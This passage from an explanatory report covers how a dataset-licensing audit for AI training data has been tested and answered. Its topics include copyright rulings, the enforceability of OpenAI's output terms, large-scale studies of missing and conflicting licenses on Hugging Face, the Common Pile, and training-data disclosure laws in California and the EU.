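The ruling may also have limited reach. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that Ross's tool didn't generate text and that it competed more directly with the plaintiff's product than the models in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do. The appeals judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to argue about its reasoning in such cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative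 AI Defendants Worried*, sides with the rightsholders.

Two federal judges in California had ruled more favorably for developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. Both cases concerned books written for human readers, so neither settles the auditors' argument about data made for training. No court in the three disputes decided whether a finetuning dataset's license binds someone who trains on it.

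### OpenAI's terms and people who never agreed to them

OpenAI's terms differ legally because they are a contract. The Stanford group accepted them when it used OpenAI's model to generate the Alpaca dataset, but a developer who downloads the finished dataset has made no agreement with OpenAI.

Longpre and colleagues consider several legal claims OpenAI might still bring. It could sue the dataset's makers for breach of contract, although publishing a dataset doesn't itself compete with OpenAI. It could accuse them of helping others to infringe its copyright, but only if it has a copyright in the output. It might also try claims such as unfair competition or misappropriation against later users. Despite OpenAI's terms, the makers of WizardCoder, a programming model, licensed it for commercial use after training it on OpenAI output.

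Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, are more doubtful that such terms are enforceable. They argue that model output is largely not copyrightable, so a company has little to license. Its terms bind at most its own customers, not other people who find the output after a customer posts it online. Even against a customer, a contract claim may fail, since some US courts will not enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright law lets anyone copy. Terms that forbid competition face further objections under antitrust law and public policy. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, AI companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms.

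The US Copyright Office took a similar view of authorship in January 2025, when it concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of a model's output. This view also undermines the licenses that makers of synthetic datasets attach to their own work. The Stanford group licensed Alpaca under CC BY-NC 4.0, but a model wrote nearly all of the text, and a copyright license has no force over text that nobody owns. The group might own the selection and arrangement of the examples, but a developer could argue that training uses little of either. The restrictions are therefore most doubtful for synthetic data, which make up nearly half of the restricted group and include many of the datasets that chatbot developers most wanted in 2023.

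Companies continue to object to this kind of training. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint that rivals had learned from its model Claude through millions of queries, and asks whether this is theft if nobody owns the answers. Those rivals allegedly queried Claude themselves, so Anthropic could at least try to enforce its terms of service against them. OpenAI would have no such contract with someone who had only downloaded Alpaca.

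## How have others responded to the audit and tested it?

The first press reports mostly repeated the auditors' findings. Slides from the group's talk for the Mozilla Foundation list coverage by the Washington Post and VentureBeat on October 25, 2023, the day the preprint came out, and by IEEE Spectrum on November 8. VentureBeat (2023) drew largely on the paper and a message from Longpre and Hooker, who wrote of a "data transparency crisis". Longpre told the Post that poor documentation was "a community-wide problem that stems from modern machine-learning practices", according to MIT News.

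Hugging Face's labels agreed with the auditors' least often. Yacine Jernite, who works on machine learning and society at the company, replied in the Post that datasets are better documented when people share them openly, and that open datasets are a first step toward transparency even if their labels are imperfect. His first point is a comparison with data that companies keep private, which the audit doesn't cover. His second is a better defense of blank fields than of wrong labels, because only a blank prompts a careful developer to look further.

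Several groups have since studied licensing on Hugging Face at a much larger scale by counting license tags, tracing datasets to their sources, or following licenses from datasets to models and applications. None of the studies discussed here repeats the audit's central step, in which a person compares a dataset's listing with what its creators wrote. The studies are therefore more useful for checking the audit's rate of missing licenses and its account of repackaging than for checking its rate of incorrect licenses.

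### Blank license fields

In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) collected 175,000 datasets from Hugging Face and found that 48,356 of them (27.6%) had a license tag. The other 72% had none, close to the audit's 69% for the same site. *Don't Trust the Label* by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, 74.7%, which matches the same counts if the 4,031 datasets tagged "unknown" or "other" are also treated as having no license.

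The agreement with the audit is weaker support than it looks, because the two studies sampled different datasets. Longpre and colleagues picked popular text datasets for finetuning, whereas Stalnaker and colleagues counted everything, including datasets that nobody downloads. Popular datasets are usually better documented. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, cite an earlier finding that 86% of the 100 most-downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. One would therefore expect the audit's sample to have far fewer blanks than the site as a whole, but it had almost as many. The auditors' counting method may explain this, if they counted a slice of a large collection as blank whenever it had no page of its own.

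Stalnaker and colleagues counted license tags, so their 72% is the share of datasets without a label. The share without any license is probably much lower, because the auditors found licenses elsewhere for most of the datasets that had none listed on Hugging Face.

Newer counts give similar results, though each covers something slightly different:

- In the forum post *Dataset: 65% of 4,893 Indic-language datasets declare no license*, the Hugging Face user hardik90 (2026) reports a scan from August 1, 2026. Unlabeled datasets made up 65.1% of the total but 46.1% of downloads, so the typical download was more likely to have a license tag than the typical dataset.
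- RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 2.9 million models and no datasets. Almost 70% had no license, compared with 62% in the smaller set of models that Stalnaker and colleagues examined.
- Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected 364,917 datasets in April 2025 and sorted 90,469 dataset licenses into categories. If each of these belongs to a different dataset, about a quarter of the datasets had a license tag.

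According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than a million datasets by September 2026, so most are newer than the audit. There is no evidence in these figures that their uploaders fill in the license field more often than earlier uploaders did. The audit's comparison of three sites can no longer be fully repeated because Meta closed one of the three, Papers with Code, in July 2025.

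Stalnaker and colleagues found that 58% of the tagged datasets they counted on Hugging Face had an open-source software license, mostly MIT or Apache 2.0. Only 2.6% had CC BY-SA 4.0, the most common license in the audit. These figures fit the auditors' suspicion that people copy the license of the code onto the data, but they fit equally well with Stalnaker and colleagues' simpler explanation that developers choose the licenses they already know.

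Provenance also includes a dataset's sources, which are documented even less often than its license. Kapitsaki (2026) analyzed 11,682 Hugging Face datasets in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, all with at least 500 downloads and a dataset card (the site's standard description page). Only 3.47% of the cards described the source data, according to a summary by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. The figure for the whole site is probably lower, since the sample excluded datasets without a card.

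### Tracing datasets to their sources

A group at LG AI Research tried to check whether a dataset's makers were entitled to grant the license they stated, a question the audit had left open. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that looks up a dataset's license terms and identifies the datasets, models, software and websites its makers used. The agent then does the same for each of those sources until it finds no more. It rates each item on 18 legal criteria, and a dataset's final rating on each criterion is the worst one found anywhere among its sources.

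Kim and colleagues started from 3,612 datasets, 3,000 from Hugging Face's most-downloaded list and 612 from the audit's own collection. The agent traced these to 17,429 items in all and found license terms for only 8,072. Of 2,852 datasets whose own terms allowed commercial use, 605 (21%) still allowed it after the agent accounted for their sources.

That is much worse than the audit's result, in which 46% of all datasets were open to commercial use, but the two percentages cover different groups. The 21% appears to cover only datasets with at least one source of their own, because the published counts for the three safest ratings in that group (135, 1,651 and 1,066) add up to exactly 2,852. A dataset with no recorded sources can't lose its rating through tracing, and 42% of the 3,612 starting datasets had none.

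The 21% figure also depends on the worst-source rule. Under that rule, if a dataset's makers used a model whose terms forbid training competitors, the ban carries over to the dataset, even though such terms may not bind people who never agreed to them. The rule also doesn't account for fair use or for makers who took only unprotected facts from a source. A cautious company might still follow it, but 21% is probably too low as an estimate of what the law permits.

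Kim and colleagues reported a firmer result on repackaging. They examined 25,266 cases in which one item was built directly on another and judged that redistribution broke the source's terms in 9,905 of them (39%). In 8,268 of these, the source did not permit redistribution at all, and in the other 1,637 the new dataset failed to meet a condition such as share-alike. The auditors had described this practice but had not counted how often it occurred.

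The LG study also gives some idea of how reliable the audit's manual labels might be, which Longpre and colleagues did not measure. Legal experts first agreed on the correct license terms and sources for 216 popular datasets. Lawyers with at least 20 hours of training in the task then worked separately. Kim and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the number of items it shared with the agreed answer by the number of distinct items across both. The lawyers averaged 87.7% for license terms and 64.2% for sources, while the agent scored 95.8% and 81.0%.

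The audit's annotators did much the same two jobs, so their records of sources are probably less reliable than their license labels, although they had GPT-4 to catch sources they missed. The lawyers' 87.7% can't be converted directly into a rate of misclassified datasets, because someone can overlook one of two license pages and still classify the dataset correctly. The agent was also much cheaper and faster, at $0.29 and 53 seconds per dataset compared with $207 and 40 minutes for a lawyer.

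### From dataset to model to application

Other researchers have followed licenses in the opposite direction, from datasets to the models trained on them and the applications that use those models. In their 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues, a group at Queen's University in Canada, linked Hugging Face datasets and models to about 136,000 GitHub repositories. They compared the licenses at both ends of each link and counted a conflict when the terms were incompatible. They then repeated the count with two other sets of compatibility rules, one from the European Commission's Licensing Assistant and one from an earlier academic study called PeaTMOSS:

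| Link | Jewitt and colleagues' rules | EU rules | PeaTMOSS rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to repository | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to repository | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The choice of rules changes the model-to-repository rate more than thirtyfold. Jewitt and colleagues' own rules cover licenses written for AI models, such as OpenRAIL, which prohibit certain harmful uses and require developers to pass the prohibitions on. In 85% of the conflicts in the second row, a developer replaced one of these licenses with a permissive one, a change that rules written for ordinary software don't detect.

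The first row is closest to the audit's subject. In that row, 37% of the conflicts involve a share-alike dataset and a model with a permissive license. This combination breaks the dataset's terms only if a model counts as an adaptation of its training data. Another 19% involve a non-commercial dataset and a permissively licensed model, which is harder to excuse.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, the same group followed complete chains, each consisting of one dataset, one model trained on it and one application that uses the model. Of 232,270 chains, 62.3% contain at least one item with no declared license. Share-alike terms on a dataset reappeared on the application in only 4.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for permissive terms. Jewitt and colleagues call the loss or replacement of terms along a chain "license laundering".

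Counting chains gives heavy weight to a few popular items, much as counting datasets gave heavy weight to five collections in the audit. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, lists 21 training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications. It alone could account for 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total, if the researchers' filters removed none of them. The researchers acknowledge the concentration and report that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model was trained on an unlicensed dataset. Clear terms for a few datasets, such as ImageNet-1K and BookCorpus, would therefore settle a large share of the problem.

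The contrast between 4.7% and 95.1% is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the 2025 study, 91% of the repository licenses were permissive, so even if application developers never looked at a dataset's license, a permissive dataset would still end up in a permissively licensed application about nine times in ten. The high survival rate therefore reflects how common permissive licenses are and isn't evidence that developers handle them carefully.

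Permissive licenses such as MIT require anyone who passes on a work to include the license text and copyright notice. In a third study from the group, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets with permissive labels on Hugging Face and found the full license text in 3.5% of them. Both the text and a copyright notice were present in 2.3%, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications. Anthropic's set of human judgments about chatbot answers, which is labeled MIT, is among the datasets without the text.

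This result can't confirm or contradict the audit's error rates, because a label can match the creators' intention and still fail the test. Its legal importance is also uncertain, because the duty to include the license text falls on people who redistribute a work. When creators upload their own dataset with only a label, the missing file makes their permission harder to document but doesn't obviously withdraw it.

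Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, report the highest conflict rate. They traced 12,180 GitHub repositories to 3,988 models and 708 datasets and found at least one conflict in 52% of the supply chains. But they define conflicts broadly, including missing licenses. They also count an MIT-licensed program that uses an Apache-licensed model as a conflict, because the two licenses treat patents and attribution differently. Jewitt and colleagues put both licenses in one category, so they would count this pair as unchanged.

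Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned, and developers had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 when the paper came out. The other developers' silence doesn't show that those reports were wrong. The study also found a possible reason why bad labels last. On dataset pages, 40% of license discussions were still unresolved after two years, whereas developers closed 61% of license issues on GitHub within a day.

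### What people did with the records

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, and its partners used the audit's records to build Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed and public-domain text. Most of it is ordinary pretraining text, but they wanted some question answering, summarization and similar tasks as well. According to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), they used the initiative's tools to select datasets that met four conditions:

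- The dataset contains English or code.
- No model generated the text.
- The audit found an open license.
- The original sources are all recognized as public domain.

A developer relying on license labels alone could have applied only the third condition. The second avoids the dispute over OpenAI's terms, and the fourth excludes datasets whose makers put an open license on other people's writing. Any mistakes in the audit's records still affect the selection, and the fourth condition relies on the source records, which are harder to get right than the license records.

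Such records save a lot of work. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), which grew out of a meeting held by Mozilla and EleutherAI, says that finding openly licensed text often requires "artisanal" manual labor. It recommends machine-readable statements of permission that stay attached to the data as developers process it.

The initiative itself has since studied other kinds of data. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) used archived web pages to track how websites changed their rules on AI crawlers. A further audit covers 3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video datasets. Mahari, Longpre and others also submitted a comment on data provenance to the US Copyright Office.

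### What disclosure laws require

Two laws now require AI developers to describe their training data. California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" in twelve categories, including how they acquired the data and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material (Orr 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*).

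Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on an official template and to adopt a copyright policy. Both duties apply even to free open-source models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

Both laws require the developer of a finished model to summarize everything the model was trained on, whereas the auditors wanted a record for each dataset that stays with the data when someone repackages it. The makers of SQuAD or Alpaca don't have to provide a summary merely for publishing a dataset. A company could also describe its data in general terms without revealing whether it had used a non-commercial dataset.

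Early disclosures are general. OpenAI's disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed third-party datasets, synthetic data, human-labeled data, and user data, according to Orr. Copyright holders can't determine from it whether OpenAI used their work. Orr thinks copyright suits have given developers a reason to write vaguely. The AI company xAI has challenged the California law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

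The European rules had little visible effect on Hugging Face a month after fines became possible. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million repository descriptions, a million discussions and 73 million commits (recorded changes) for mentions of the AI Act and found about 1,570 genuine ones. The descriptions that mention the Act mostly state who is responsible for compliance and rarely explain how anyone achieved it. Counting mentions is a narrow measure of the rules' effect, since uploaders can add a license or list sources without mentioning the law, and most don't develop general-purpose models.

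Orr doubts that more detailed summaries would solve the problem. A list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why its makers included it. Documentation written afterwards tends to make improvised decisions look planned, so readers can't see which choices they might have disputed. For example, companies don't explain how their web crawlers decide which pages to collect first, although such decisions can favor older, well-linked sites in English.

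The same objection applies to the auditors' Data Provenance Card, which has no field for the dataset makers' reasons. A developer can check a license without those reasons, but anyone who wants to know why a model has seen much more writing about some subjects than others needs them.
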